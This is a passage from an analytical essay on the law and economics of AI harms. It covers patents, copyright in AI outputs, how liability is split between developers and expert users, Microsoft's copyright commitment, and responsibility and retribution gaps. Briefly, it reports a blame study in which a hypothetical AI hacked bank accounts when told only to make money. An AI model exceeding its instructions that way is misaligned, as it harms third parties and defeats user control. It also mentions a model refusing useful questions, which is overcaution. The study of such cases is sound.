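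The contrast with land is also weaker than it looks, because nuisance is itself a tort, and tort law applies to people who build dangerous machines whether or not they hold a patent. Lee acknowledges that other bodies of law restrict the use of patented inventions, but objects that the patent itself does not.

### Too much innovation, the wrong kind, or badly designed?

Lee thinks the asymmetry leads to too much innovation, the wrong mix of innovations, and poor design. The accident model supports these claims to different degrees.

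Under the equation Hylton uses, a developer with no liability has too strong an incentive to release only if the harm it doesn't pay for exceeds the benefit it doesn't receive. Lee accepts that these two externalities may cancel out for some inventions, and that the patent system undersupplies inventions with large benefits to other people. He still believes the system encourages too much innovation overall. He may be right, but that depends on the total external harm and the total external benefit, which he says are very hard to measure.

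The argument about the mix is much stronger. Lee compares a petrol engine that wastes fuel with a hybrid. If both sell equally well at the same price, patents reward their inventors equally, although one pollutes far more. The same would apply to two AI tools that each cost $3 million to develop and bring in $5 million. One transcribes meetings and causes $500,000 of harm to strangers. The other clones voices and helps fraudsters steal $6 million. Each makes $2 million in profit, and stronger patents would make both more attractive to develop, so only liability or regulation would favour the less harmful one. If the developers had to pay for the harm, the transcription tool would still earn $1.5 million, while the voice cloner would lose $4 million.

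Poor design is a failure of care, and in the simple model the size of the reward doesn't affect care. Lee's example is a patented system that predicts where crimes will happen and prompts police officers to "scan for broken glass", following a theory that visible disorder leads to crime. He argues that accountable inventors might have removed the prompt or added safeguards against biased policing. He may well be right, but the distortion in the design comes from the missing liability. Cancelling the patent would only have reduced the inventors' income, without giving them any reason to change the software.

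Patents can still affect care indirectly, as other large rewards do. Two laboratories racing to patent the same method have more at stake than two racing only to sell it, because the loser may need the winner's permission to use its own invention. This widens the gap between winning and losing, and a wider gap led teams to cut safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each year of testing between filing and sale also uses up a year of protection.

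Lee proposes a modest remedy in which patent examiners could flag an application and require a "Societal Impacts" section that lists the invention's foreseeable harms. They could reject an incomplete or insincere list, but would rarely refuse a patent because of the harms on it. This would not formally change the inventor's share of liability, but it might raise it in practice, because a developer that had described a danger to the patent office would find it hard to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. The developer's lawyers would therefore presumably want the section to be as vague as possible, much as VandeHei and Allen expect product liability to discourage candour.

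### Inventions we would be better off without

Buccafusco and Weinstein, in *Antisocial Innovation*, claim that a "distressingly high number" of innovations make life worse. They focus on inventions that profit the innovator and its customers but harm society. After California banned menthol and other cigarette flavourings, some manufacturers switched to a synthetic chemical that produces menthol's cooling sensation without the banned flavour. Its value to them comes largely from weakening the ban. Other examples include software that tracks warehouse workers' movements and bathroom breaks, and bump stocks, which make a semi-automatic rifle fire like a machine gun.

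Buccafusco and Weinstein say that patent and antitrust law treat all innovation as valuable, which they call the "Inverse Precautionary Principle". They want lawmakers to abandon this presumption and to examine some kinds of innovation before they reach the market. Their examples are persuasive individually, but they don't establish how common such inventions are. Some also involve a kind of harm that the accident model leaves out, because it counts only net losses. A pricing algorithm that charges each shopper as much as possible may be objectionable, but it mostly moves money from shoppers to shops.

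The usual defence of patent law is that other laws should deal with harm. Lee mostly agrees. A patent examiner has to decide early, when many harms are still speculative, and knows more about engineering than about its social effects. The examiner also can't control how people use the invention. If an engine pollutes badly only at full power, a regulator can limit that use, whereas the patent office can only grant or refuse the patent.

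Refusing a patent on a harmful invention can increase the harm. Suppose the holder of a patent on voice-cloning software sells 1,000 copies, and each causes $20 of harm. Without the patent, rivals copy the program, the price falls and 3,000 copies sell, so the harm rises from $20,000 to $60,000. Refusal reduces harm only if it discourages someone from inventing the program.

The defence seems right that other laws are the better tool for dealing with harms, but it assumes that those laws work. Lee's main example is Facebook's patented system for filtering what users see, which he blames for worsening political polarisation. No ordinary tort claim covers that harm. Where tort law does cover a harm caused by AI, the defence still depends on how well the liability rules work.

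### Copyright in AI outputs and the demand for AI

Copyright in an AI output belongs to the user if it belongs to anyone, so the human-authorship rule affects the developer only through what users will pay. After a US court held that AI-generated art could not be copyrighted, the price of AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32 percent, according to research by Li, Cheah and Kim that Yang and Zhang cite. The amount artists can pay for AI tools may fall by a larger percentage. An illustrator who charged $100 for a picture and valued her time at $60 could spend up to $40 on AI, but if her price fell to $68, she could spend only $8.

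Chinese courts, by contrast, have granted copyright for some AI-generated images, and people there also saw possible consequences for developers. "There's a trillion-dollar AI industry behind that 500-yuan ruling," the lawyer Qiao Wanli said in The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI generated image*.

Yang and Zhang model the effect with creators whose skill *x* runs from 0 to 1. A high-quality work is worth 1 to consumers and a low-quality work is worth nothing. A creator who works by hand produces a high-quality work with probability *x*, receives a share β of its value and bears a cost *c*ₕ, so the expected payoff is

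β*x* − *c*ₕ.

A creator who uses AI expects

ϕβ[λ*X* + (1 − λ)*x*] − *c*ₐ − *p*.

Here *X* is the quality of the model, λ is how much the result depends on the model rather than the creator, *c*ₐ is the creator's own cost, and *p* is the price of the AI service. ϕ measures how well the law protects AI works. At ϕ = 1, AI works get the same protection as human works.

The table applies these formulas to values that Yang and Zhang use in their charts (β = 0.6, *c*ₕ = 0.3, *c*ₐ = 0.05, λ = 0.6 and *X* = 0.4).

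| Protection of AI works (ϕ) | Creators who use AI when it is free | Most that a creator of skill 0.5 would pay for it | Quality of the next model if it can learn only from new human works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Full protection roughly doubles what the middling creator would pay, compared with protection of 0.6. Yang and Zhang assume that competition forces the developer to offer creators the best deal it can without making a loss, so stronger demand leads to a better AI model rather than higher profits. A developer with fewer rivals would keep some of the extra revenue.

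The last column of the table shows the opposite effect. Yang and Zhang assume that only high-quality human works can improve a model, so a company that has already used the older works depends on new ones. At full protection, even the most skilled creators switch to AI, no new human works appear, and the model stays at its original quality of 0.40. Denying copyright may therefore reduce demand for AI today but help developers later.

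These figures assume that the company can train on human works without paying, which Yang and Zhang call generous fair use. They find that free training is best for model quality and overall welfare when plenty of older works remain unused. When those works run out, a moderate payment is better because it gives skilled creators a reason to keep working by hand. If the payment is very high, the company buys nothing and creators earn nothing from training. Payment and copyright rules therefore need to be set together. Yang and Zhang conclude that if US law lets developers train for free, strong copyright in AI works would probably slow AI development once data is scarce.

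Some evidence suggests that AI displaces human creators. Goldberg and Lam studied an online marketplace that began to accept AI-generated art. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the number of images for sale rose sharply while the number of human-made ones fell. However, they studied the arrival of AI, not a change in copyright.

The model is hard to apply in practice because it requires someone to tell AI works from human ones. According to Brookings' *AI and the visual arts*, the US Copyright Office has no means of doing so unless applicants disclose what they used. An illustrator who doesn't disclose using AI may get full protection whatever the rule says, so the rule could reduce demand mostly among honest users.

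The model also leaves out harm to third parties, so the worst an AI work can do is be worth nothing. Suppose instead that each work carried the same small risk of defaming or defrauding a stranger. Raising protection from 0.6 to 1 would then increase both the number of AI works and the expected harm by about 36 percent. Stronger copyright protection would raise the activity level without giving the developer any new reason to take care.

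### Paying for research while charging for harm

If intellectual property can't charge for harm, lawmakers can combine a separate charge with a separate reward. *It's All in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014) works out such a combination for two polluting firms that research cleaner technology. Each firm's technology depends on its own research plus a fraction α of the other firm's, because some knowledge spreads.

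Strict liability makes each firm take account of the harm from its own pollution, but not the benefit of its research to the other firm. Endres and colleagues therefore add a subsidy for each unit of research, equal to α times the value to the other firm of a slight improvement in its technology. With both in place, each firm chooses the levels of pollution and research that are best for society. The firm that is better at research gets the larger subsidy because its knowledge goes to a firm with worse technology, which gains more from an improvement.

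The same calculation could apply to AI safety research. Suppose a project costs a strictly liable developer $1 million and saves it $800,000 in damages. A rival can use half of the results, which saves it $400,000. Society would gain $200,000 from the project, but the developer would lose $200,000, so it won't do it. A subsidy of $400,000 fixes this. A patent might also make the project pay by letting the developer charge rivals, but some of them would then decline to buy the safer method, which they would get for free under the subsidy.

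Ramakrishnan objects that a developer could take a general grant and still make its model refuse useful questions. Endres and colleagues' subsidy answers part of this objection because it is tied to each unit of research, so a firm gets the money only by doing the research. But the subsidy would not reward useful answers, whose benefits come from people using them rather than from shared knowledge.

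The result also requires the government to know each firm's research costs. If it doesn't, and has to set one subsidy and one liability rule for all firms, strict liability can no longer reach the best outcome. Only a rule that Endres and colleagues call double negligence may do so, and in some cases nothing can. Under this rule, a firm avoids liability only if it meets both an emissions standard and a technology standard. Under fairly modest conditions, double negligence does better than negligence with an emissions standard alone, which does better than strict liability.

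For an AI developer, double negligence might mean keeping the rate of harmful outputs below a limit and reaching a required level of safety technology. The government would have to set both standards. Endres and colleagues assume that the government knows how much damage each level of pollution does and how much knowledge spreads between firms. That assumption is more plausible for soot than for AI. They also assume that the firms don't compete. A developer that fell behind a rival while doing the required research would probably need a larger subsidy than their formula gives.

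## Dividing liability between developer and user

When a developer avoids liability, the user often has to pay instead. In the consulting example, the firm that published the false accusation owes the competitor damages, while the developer keeps its fee. Whether this makes the developer careless depends largely on how much more the firm would pay for a safer model.

### When the split makes little difference

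Suppose the firm would pay $6,500 for a year's access if it ran no risk of liability. If the model is untested, the reports have a 1.5 percent chance of costing a competitor $300,000 that year, an expected loss of $4,500. Testing costs the developer $1,500 per customer and lowers the chance to 0.5 percent, which reduces the expected loss to $1,500.

If the firm is liable and can see whether the developer tested, it will pay up to $5,000 for the tested model and $2,000 for the untested one. The developer makes $3,500 by testing and $2,000 by not testing. If the developer is liable instead, the firm will pay $6,500 for either model, but the developer bears the expected damages. The developer still makes $3,500 by testing and $2,000 by not testing, so moving the liability changes only the price.

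*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) gives the general version for products that may injure their buyers. A seller's profit depends on the sum of its production cost, its expected liability and the losses its buyers expect to bear. Shifting a loss from the buyer to the seller leaves that sum unchanged, apart from the cost of lawsuits. A user who has to compensate outsiders, and can afford to, is in much the same position as an injured buyer.

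But one of the parties to the bargain has to be liable, or the firm won't pay more for the tested model than for an untested one. The competitor can't pay for the tests instead, because it doesn't know in advance that it will be the one accused.

The bargain also fails if the firm can't see whether the developer tested. Like Shavell's restaurants, the developer then can't charge more for being careful, so it doesn't test and the firm offers only $2,000. The developer would be better off if the law made it liable, because it would then test and make $3,500.

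Daughety and Reinganum describe several problems with having the developer accept liability by contract. Once the developer has tested the model, the firm using it could offer to give up its protection in return for a lower price, which would save both of them the expected legal costs. A developer that foresees this offer has no reason to test. Such renegotiation seems unlikely for a service sold to millions of customers on standard terms, but another problem fits AI well. Every customer uses the same model, so no single customer's contract affects how carefully the developer trains it. Each customer would rather take the cheaper contract without protection and rely on the others' contracts to keep the developer careful.

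### Users who cannot pay

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study products such as guns and lawnmowers, which often hurt someone other than the maker or buyer. They show that making only the user liable gives the best result if users can pay for the harm and can see how safe the product is. Users then handle the product carefully, pay for worthwhile safety features, and buy only as much as is worth the risk.

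If the consulting firm has only $100,000, it would expect to lose $1,500 a year with the untested model and $500 with the tested one. It would therefore pay only $1,000 more for the tested model. The tests cost $1,500, so the developer would skip them. Hay and Spier's remedy is to make the user pay what it can and the manufacturer pay the rest. The developer would then owe the other $200,000 of any loss. Testing would save it $2,000 in expected damages and raise the price by $1,000, so it would test. The firm would still be too careless in its own checking, because it could lose only $100,000.

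This remedy works less well when users differ. In Hay and Spier's numerical example, a product costs $10 to make. Out of every hundred buyers, 99 do no harm and value it at $12.99, while one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them could pay damages. If the manufacturer isn't liable, it charges $10 and everyone buys. If it is liable, it must charge $13 to cover the average harm, which is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They stop buying, so the price rises to $310 and only the harmful buyer remains. The total gain from a hundred buyers falls from about $296 to one cent.

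Hay and Spier assume that the manufacturer can't tell its buyers apart. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can often tell its customers apart, at least roughly, and may refuse to serve someone who keeps asking for help with break-ins, or charge them more. A developer that publishes its model's weights is much closer to the gun maker, because it has little ability to tell its users apart.

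They make the user pay first because they assume that users can see how safe a product is, but manufacturers can't see how carefully users behave. The first assumption is doubtful for AI.

### An expert who can check

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, examine what happens when users can't see how much a developer invests in accuracy. The user is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who chooses between a safe act and a risky one. A doctor, for example, might choose between prescribing an established drug and operating. The risky act yields *V* more than the safe one, but with probability *q* circumstances are bad, and it then also causes harm *H* to someone else and damages the expert's reputation.

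The developer first decides how much to spend on accuracy, which others cannot see, and sets a price. The expert then decides whether to buy. The AI system gives a favourable or unfavourable signal about the risky act. With probability *A*, the system's accuracy, the signal is reliable and correct. Otherwise the system is hallucinating (its answer rests on false information), and the signal is no better than a coin toss. Before acting, the expert can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

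After a favourable signal, the chance that circumstances are bad is

(1 − *A*)*q* / [(1 + *A*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *A*)*q*].

For example, a risky act might pay $1,000 and do $10,000 of harm in bad circumstances, which occur 30 percent of the time. Without the AI system, a liable expert would choose the safe act, because the expected harm is $3,000. A favourable signal from the system lowers the chance of bad circumstances to 12.5 percent at an accuracy of 0.5, and to about 4.5 percent at 0.8. The expected harm is then $1,250 at 0.5 and about $450 at 0.8, so a liable expert who doesn't check will act only at 0.8. An expert who owes no damages and has no reputation to lose will act at both accuracies, because they gain $1,000 and bear none of the harm.

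Checking can make the less accurate system useful. Suppose a check costs $100 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. At an accuracy of 0.5, the system gives a favourable signal in 600 of every 1,000 cases, and circumstances are bad in 75 of these. Acting on all 600 would earn $600,000 and do $750,000 of harm. If the expert checks all 600, 400 pass, of which 15 are bad. Acting on those 400 earns $400,000, and subtracting $150,000 of harm and $60,000 for the checks leaves a net gain of $190,000.

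A liable expert will do this, because the expert receives the gain, pays for the checks and owes the damages. De Chiara and colleagues show that user liability always leads to the right decisions about when to check and when to act, given the system's accuracy. If the developer is liable instead, an expert with no reputation at stake never checks, because checking costs $100 and saves the expert nothing.

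But user liability gives the developer no reason to improve the system. The expert can't see the improvement, so the developer can't charge more for it, and the expert pays any damages. When the expert doesn't check, a liable developer saves *qH*/2 for each unit of accuracy it adds. In the example, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75 would save the developer $375,000 per 1,000 cases.

### Why the best rule changes with accuracy

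If this upgrade costs $150,000 per 1,000 cases, the developer will pay for it only when the developer is liable. A system that starts at 0.9 has less room to improve, so suppose raising its accuracy to 0.95 costs $50,000 and saves $75,000 in damages. The table shows the total gain per 1,000 cases, after harm and all costs, for an expert with no reputation at stake.

| Starting accuracy | User liable | Developer liable | Best possible |
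|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $190,000 (checks, no upgrade) | $125,000 (upgrade, no checks) | $260,000 (both) |
| 0.9 | $542,000 (checks, no upgrade) | $565,000 (upgrade, no checks) | $565,000 (upgrade, no checks) |

At 0.5, hallucinations are common and the expert's checks are worth more than the upgrade. At 0.9, the upgrade is worth more, and once the developer has made it, checking is no longer worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads to worthwhile checking, and that above some level of accuracy developer liability is always better. A country could therefore sensibly start with user liability and switch as systems improve. It might also need different rules for different uses at the same time, because a model can be very accurate on contracts and poor on rare diseases.

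If the expert could see the system's accuracy, user liability would give the best result in both rows. In the first row, the expert would pay up to $220,000 more for the upgraded system, so the developer would make the $150,000 improvement. This is Hay and Spier's result again. Independent tests that let customers see how often a model hallucinates in their own kind of work would therefore strengthen the case for user liability. De Chiara and colleagues also treat each sale as a single event, but a developer that hopes to sell next year's model to the same hospital has some reason to improve this year's, even without liability.

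Dividing the damages weakens both the expert's incentive to check and the developer's incentive to upgrade. At an accuracy of 0.5, an expert who owes about 44 percent of the damages will check. The developer owes the remaining 56 percent but still would not pay $150,000 for the upgrade, which would save it only about $42,000 because the expert's checks catch most mistakes.

### How improvements can backfire

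Reputation can partly replace liability. An expert who owes no damages but loses $5,000 worth of reputation from a harmful result will still check the system's output when its accuracy is between about 0.14 and 0.68. Below that range the expert doesn't use the system, and above it the expert acts on the output without checking.

This can produce too much checking as well as too little. At an accuracy of 0.3, the expert checks and acts on the signals that pass, even though the harm to patients outweighs the gains. A liable expert would choose the safe act. De Chiara and colleagues also describe a case in which developer liability makes experts too timid to use the system at all. This appears to be a mistake. An expert who would check and act when liable for damages should be at least as willing to do so when not liable, and the conditions in the proof hold only if a check could catch more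 than 100 percent of hallucinations.

The other surprising results hold up. A more accurate system can make everyone worse off by ending useful checks. At an accuracy of 0.65, an expert who has a reputation to protect checks the system's output, and the total gain is about $270,000 per 1,000 cases. At 0.70, the expert trusts the system enough to stop checking. The extra harm turns the gain into a loss of $35,000, and a liable developer that can't cheaply improve the system would stop selling it. If the expert were liable instead, they would keep checking until accuracy reached about 0.95.

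Better checking can also make the system less accurate. When the expert catches more mistakes, a liable developer pays for fewer of them, so it saves less by preventing them. Suppose the developer can raise accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 for $40,000. If the expert's checks catch 70 percent of hallucinations, the developer makes the improvement because it saves $45,000 in damages. If they catch 80 percent, the improvement saves only $30,000, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't make it. Even then, the improvement would be worth about $103,000 to everyone together. The developer ignores most of this benefit because the expert, who can't see the improvement, won't pay for it.

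### Liability for users who did not check

A rule could make the developer liable if the user checked the output, and the user liable otherwise. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule removes much of the case for plain user liability, but the finding depends on what a court can observe. If the court can see that an expert paid for a check but not what the check found, an expert with no reputation at stake will pay the $100, ignore the result and leave the developer to pay the damages. And if the system is so accurate that nobody checks it, the developer never pays damages, so it stops improving the system.

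In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a related rule, "manufacturer residual liability", for robots that a human operator partly controls. A careless operator pays, the victim bears the loss if only the victim was careless, and the manufacturer pays if both were careful.

| | Victim careful | Victim careless |
|---|---|---|
| Operator careful | Manufacturer pays | Victim bears the loss |
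| Operator careless | Operator pays | Operator, victim or both, depending on the country's negligence rule |

Under Hay and Spier's rule, the manufacturer pays when the user has too little money, whereas under Guerra and colleagues' rule, it pays when the user did nothing wrong. Under the second rule, the developer would owe the competitor $300,000 if the consulting firm's analyst had traced every claim in the report to a source and still missed a convincing fabrication. If nobody had checked, the firm would owe the money. But a careless firm with only $100,000 would leave the competitor $200,000 short, so there is some reason to combine the two rules.

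Under Guerra and colleagues' rule, a court has to decide whether the operator and the victim took reasonable care. For example, the operator of a surgical robot might have ignored its alerts, skipped maintenance or used it on the wrong patient. The court doesn't have to decide how much safety research the manufacturer should have done, which Guerra and colleagues think courts can't judge. Like any strictly liable developer, a manufacturer that pays for the remaining harm has its own reason to do the right amount of research.

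Careful operators pay no damages under this rule, so they may use their robots too much, as careful drivers do under negligence. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to correct this by charging a fee for each use equal to its risk. AI developers already charge many customers by the amount of text they process, so such a fee would be fairly easy to collect. But the fee would be crude, because a thousand words of a birthday speech would cost the same as a thousand words about a competitor's accounts, even though the risks differ.

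Manufacturers would also have a reason to record what operators do, since proof of carelessness would shift the loss to the operator. Guerra and colleagues suggest black boxes in cars and decision logs in surgical robots. They see this incentive as an advantage because a victim would struggle to get such evidence. But a developer could use the same records to portray an ordinary oversight as negligence, and users could be blamed for failures they couldn't control. De Chiara and colleagues note that some AI developers already warn customers that their models make mistakes and urge them to verify the output. If a court treated every failure to verify as careless, the rule would revert to user liability.

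The standard of care would have to change as systems improve. In the example, a reasonable expert checks at an accuracy of 0.5 but not at 0.95. If courts didn't require a check at 0.95, the developer of the more accurate system would be liable for its rare mistakes and would keep improving it. This avoids the problem with requiring a check in every case. But courts would need to know how accurate the system was when the expert relied on it, and usually only the developer has good evidence of that.

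### Microsoft's copyright promise

Some developers take on liability voluntarily. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over its Copilot assistants or their output, and to pay any judgment or settlement, as Lucariello (2023) reported in *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment*. Microsoft later extended the promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, which companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. The promise excludes free and consumer products, according to Microsoft's FAQ. Microsoft accepts this liability even though, according to the same FAQ, it claims no ownership of the output.

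Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions on the promise for services that customers can configure. A company that builds a writing assistant on Azure must instruct the model to avoid infringement, test whether its product reproduces other people's work, keep a report of the results and fix any significant problem. It must also switch on filters that block protected text and attempts to get around the safeguards. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove that it did all this. Customers of Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants, lose their cover if they connect an outside model, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert.

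This is close to the rule under which the developer pays only if the user checked. Microsoft can verify compliance more easily than a court could, because it supplies the filters and specifies what evidence customers must keep. It can also change the conditions, though customers generally get six months to adopt a new safeguard.

The most obvious reason to offer such cover is to win customers. A small publisher may fear a single ruinous lawsuit, while Microsoft can spread the cost of a few lawsuits over many subscriptions. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that the promise may also commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. Customers can't see that investment, but they know that Microsoft will lose money if it invests too little. Because the promise is part of the standard terms, customers can't weaken that commitment by individually choosing a cheaper version without cover.

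Economists have long argued that a warranty can show buyers which products are good, an idea Daughety and Reinganum trace to a 1977 paper by Michael Spence. Suppose customers would pay $300 a year for cover against copyright claims. A developer with good filters expects one customer in 10,000 to face a $1 million claim each year, so the cover costs it $100 per customer. A developer with poor filters expects one in 1,000, so the cover costs it $1,000. Only the careful developer gains by offering cover, so customers can infer that it is careful. If claims were so rare that cover cost the careless developer only $200, both would offer it and customers could not tell which was careful.

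The second case seems closer to the truth. Adobe had made a similar promise for its Firefly image generator in June 2023, according to *Microsoft commits to cover copyright violation costs for GenAI services*, and OpenAI now offers business customers cover as well. When competing developers all make the promise, customers can't use it to identify the most careful one. Microsoft was also already defending a lawsuit over GitHub Copilot, its tool for writing code, so whether or not it protected its customers, it had to argue in court that its models were lawful. Daughety and Reinganum add that a company may resist paying when a claim arrives, so buyers have to judge the quality of the promise as well as the product.

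The promise can still make Microsoft more careful, even if it doesn't show how careful the company was before, because Microsoft won't have to pay for any infringing passage that its filters stop. But this incentive applies only to intellectual property claims, where a filter can compare the output with known works. A similar filter can't detect a false accusation that nobody has made before.

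## Achievement gaps and retribution gaps

Fees and damages pass between companies, but admiration, anger and punishment usually fall on people, and these can also affect how much care people take. An analyst may check a report because she would be ashamed of a mistake, and an engineer may skip a test because nobody will connect him with a resulting accident. Some philosophers argue that AI weakens the link between people and results, so that there is nobody to blame for some harms or to praise for some successes.

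### Machines that nobody controls

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

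A machine that learns while it works doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The building's operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Such systems learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

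His conclusion seems too strong. The manufacturer couldn't predict this particular delay, but it knew that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes keep people waiting. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible if it sold the lift without a proper warning. American negligence law is similar. According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, it is enough that the defendant should have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if not the precise way it happened. He is also unpersuaded by the defence that an AI model is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation. Every developer knows that language models invent things, even though no engineer could have predicted the exact accusation in the consulting example.

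A smaller gap remains when a developer tested properly, warned its customers and released a useful system that still hurt someone. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the difference matters in these cases because the law can compensate a victim without finding anyone guilty.

### Anger that compensation leaves behind

Danaher argues for the retribution gap in six steps:

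1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to punish that agent or whoever is responsible for it. Many moral and legal philosophers think this is right.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm of this kind.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or the people who make and program them.
4. But neither the robots nor these people will deserve punishment.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
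6. Greater use of robots will therefore create retribution gaps.

To support the first step, Danaher cites evidence that people readily see events as somebody's doing and will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. In choosing a punishment, they give more weight to what the offender deserves than to the good the punishment might do.

The second step doesn't require robots to be more dangerous than people. Suppose self-driving cars have half as many accidents per mile as human drivers, and their share of all driving rises from 1 to 50 percent. Total accidents would fall by about a quarter, but self-driving cars would cause fifty times as many as before.

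The fourth step is the most contestable. Danaher doubts that robots have the beliefs and intentions that guilt requires. Programmers have them, but he thinks they deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. If 200 engineers worked on a system and none expected it to hurt anyone, each may deserve a little blame at most, and their total blame may fall far short of the harm.

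Fines on a company don't fully satisfy people either. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers punished, as well as their banks. He expects unsatisfied anger to produce scapegoats and weaken trust in the courts, though it may also help reformers who want punishment to aim at preventing harm.

Recent experiments give some idea of whom people would blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacked bank accounts after its user told it only to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 50 participants in the first study rated the system's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. In a second study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the user's blame at 87 and the system's at 47.

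Another study added a developer. In one version, the developer released the system to beat its competitors even though its own tests had shown that the system could attack banks. Participants gave this developer a blame rating of 78. They judged a developer that had skipped the tests about as harshly. Adding the developer reduced the blame on a user who had given the innocent instruction but hardly changed the blame on the AI.

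Neither of these is a retribution gap, because both developers had behaved badly and people were ready to blame them. The same is true of a developer that drops its tests to win a race. Danaher's fourth step is more plausible for a developer that did everything it reasonably could, a case Carro and Lagnado did not ask about.

Danaher considers whether people might satisfy their anger by blaming the machine itself, as Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Many people seem willing to blame a machine even if they don't think it has much of an inner life. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault mock jurors assigned to an AI system and how much they thought the AI systems they themselves used could plan or feel.

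Danaher worries that manufacturers might exploit this tendency by designing robots that attract blame away from the company. It may be easier for a company to shed some blame by publishing a more detailed description of its product's components. In their last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The average blame on the user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 when the system was described as a single unit. They didn't test whether a developer would benefit in the same way.

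### Whether the anger justifies punishment

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, objects that the desire to punish has less moral authority than Danaher's argument suggests. He relies on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's account, in which anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterrence. But an angry person feels that the wrongdoer should suffer whether or not any good comes of it. Since evolution favoured this feeling because of punishment's effects, the feeling is poor evidence that punishment is valuable apart from them. Kraaijeveld concludes that the desire for retribution can't justify punishing anyone, although some other argument might.

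Kraaijeveld illustrates the danger with events in Arizona. In 2018 a self-driving car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg. People in a city near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with the accident. He admits that nobody can be certain the attackers were taking revenge for Herzberg's death.

He thinks people should learn to control the impulse, much as psychologists have proposed for unconscious racial bias. They might rehearse a rule such as "if a robot causes harm and I can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is the wrong response" until it becomes automatic.

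This objection weakens the retribution gap as a moral problem but not as a social one. Kraaijeveld accepts that people can keep wanting a punishment even after a philosopher has shown that the desire proves nothing. Danaher never says that somebody ought to suffer in these cases, and he agrees that if nobody deserves punishment, no deserving person has escaped it. Their positions are therefore closer than the title of Kraaijeveld's paper suggests.

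The proposed remedy looks optimistic. To apply the rule, people would first have to know that nobody was to blame, which could take investigators years to establish, and the company involved would have an interest in claiming this from the start.

If Wiegman is right that anger is useful because it deters, its effect on safety depends on whom it affects. Slashing the tyres of a Waymo van gives Uber no reason to test its cars better. Companies might even conclude that, however careful they are, the public will punish them for one another's accidents.

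### Success without achievement

Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, retired in 2019, three years after losing 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He said he could no longer be at the top even if he became the best human player. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, fear that automation will similarly take opportunities for achievement away from many workers.

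Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement by four factors. The first is the value of the result. The second is the person's causal contribution, which must involve more than luck, so a lottery winner has not achieved her wealth. The third is the effort, time or stress it took. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur does, but she has spent years training for it. The fourth is whether the person acted voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm weigh these factors together and don't require all four, so someone who finished a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something.

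Automation can weaken the first three even when people keep their jobs. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm may run further than ever, but the software does the planning, and what is left for the worker to do is less valuable. People who supervise machines keep more of the credit, though not always all of it. AlphaGo's designers couldn't claim its winning moves as their own, because the program had learned strategies that surprised them. They could still take credit for building AlphaGo, which was surely an achievement of a different kind.

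Danaher and Nyholm describe achievement gaps as the positive counterpart of responsibility gaps. A critic of their argument accepts that automation threatens achievement at work but thinks the comparison rests on an ambiguity. An achievement is something we praise people for, not a form of praise. A true responsibility gap would exist only if praising someone seemed appropriate but there was nobody appropriate to praise. If machines do all the work in a warehouse, praising anyone seems out of place, so there is no such gap. Nor is there one if the supervisor deserves praise.

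Learning the facts later doesn't create a gap either. Suppose a man gets a birthday message from a friend he hasn't heard from in years. He is grateful until he learns that the friend's calendar sent it automatically, and then gratitude no longer seems appropriate.

This seems right about the word "gap". Similar reasoning counts against the retribution gap, because punishment isn't appropriate if nobody deserves it. In both cases, the mismatch that remains is between what people feel and what anyone deserves. But the label makes little difference to incentives, because an analyst who expects no admiration for a good report has lost one reason to work hard on it.

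### Credit needs effort, blame needs only carelessness

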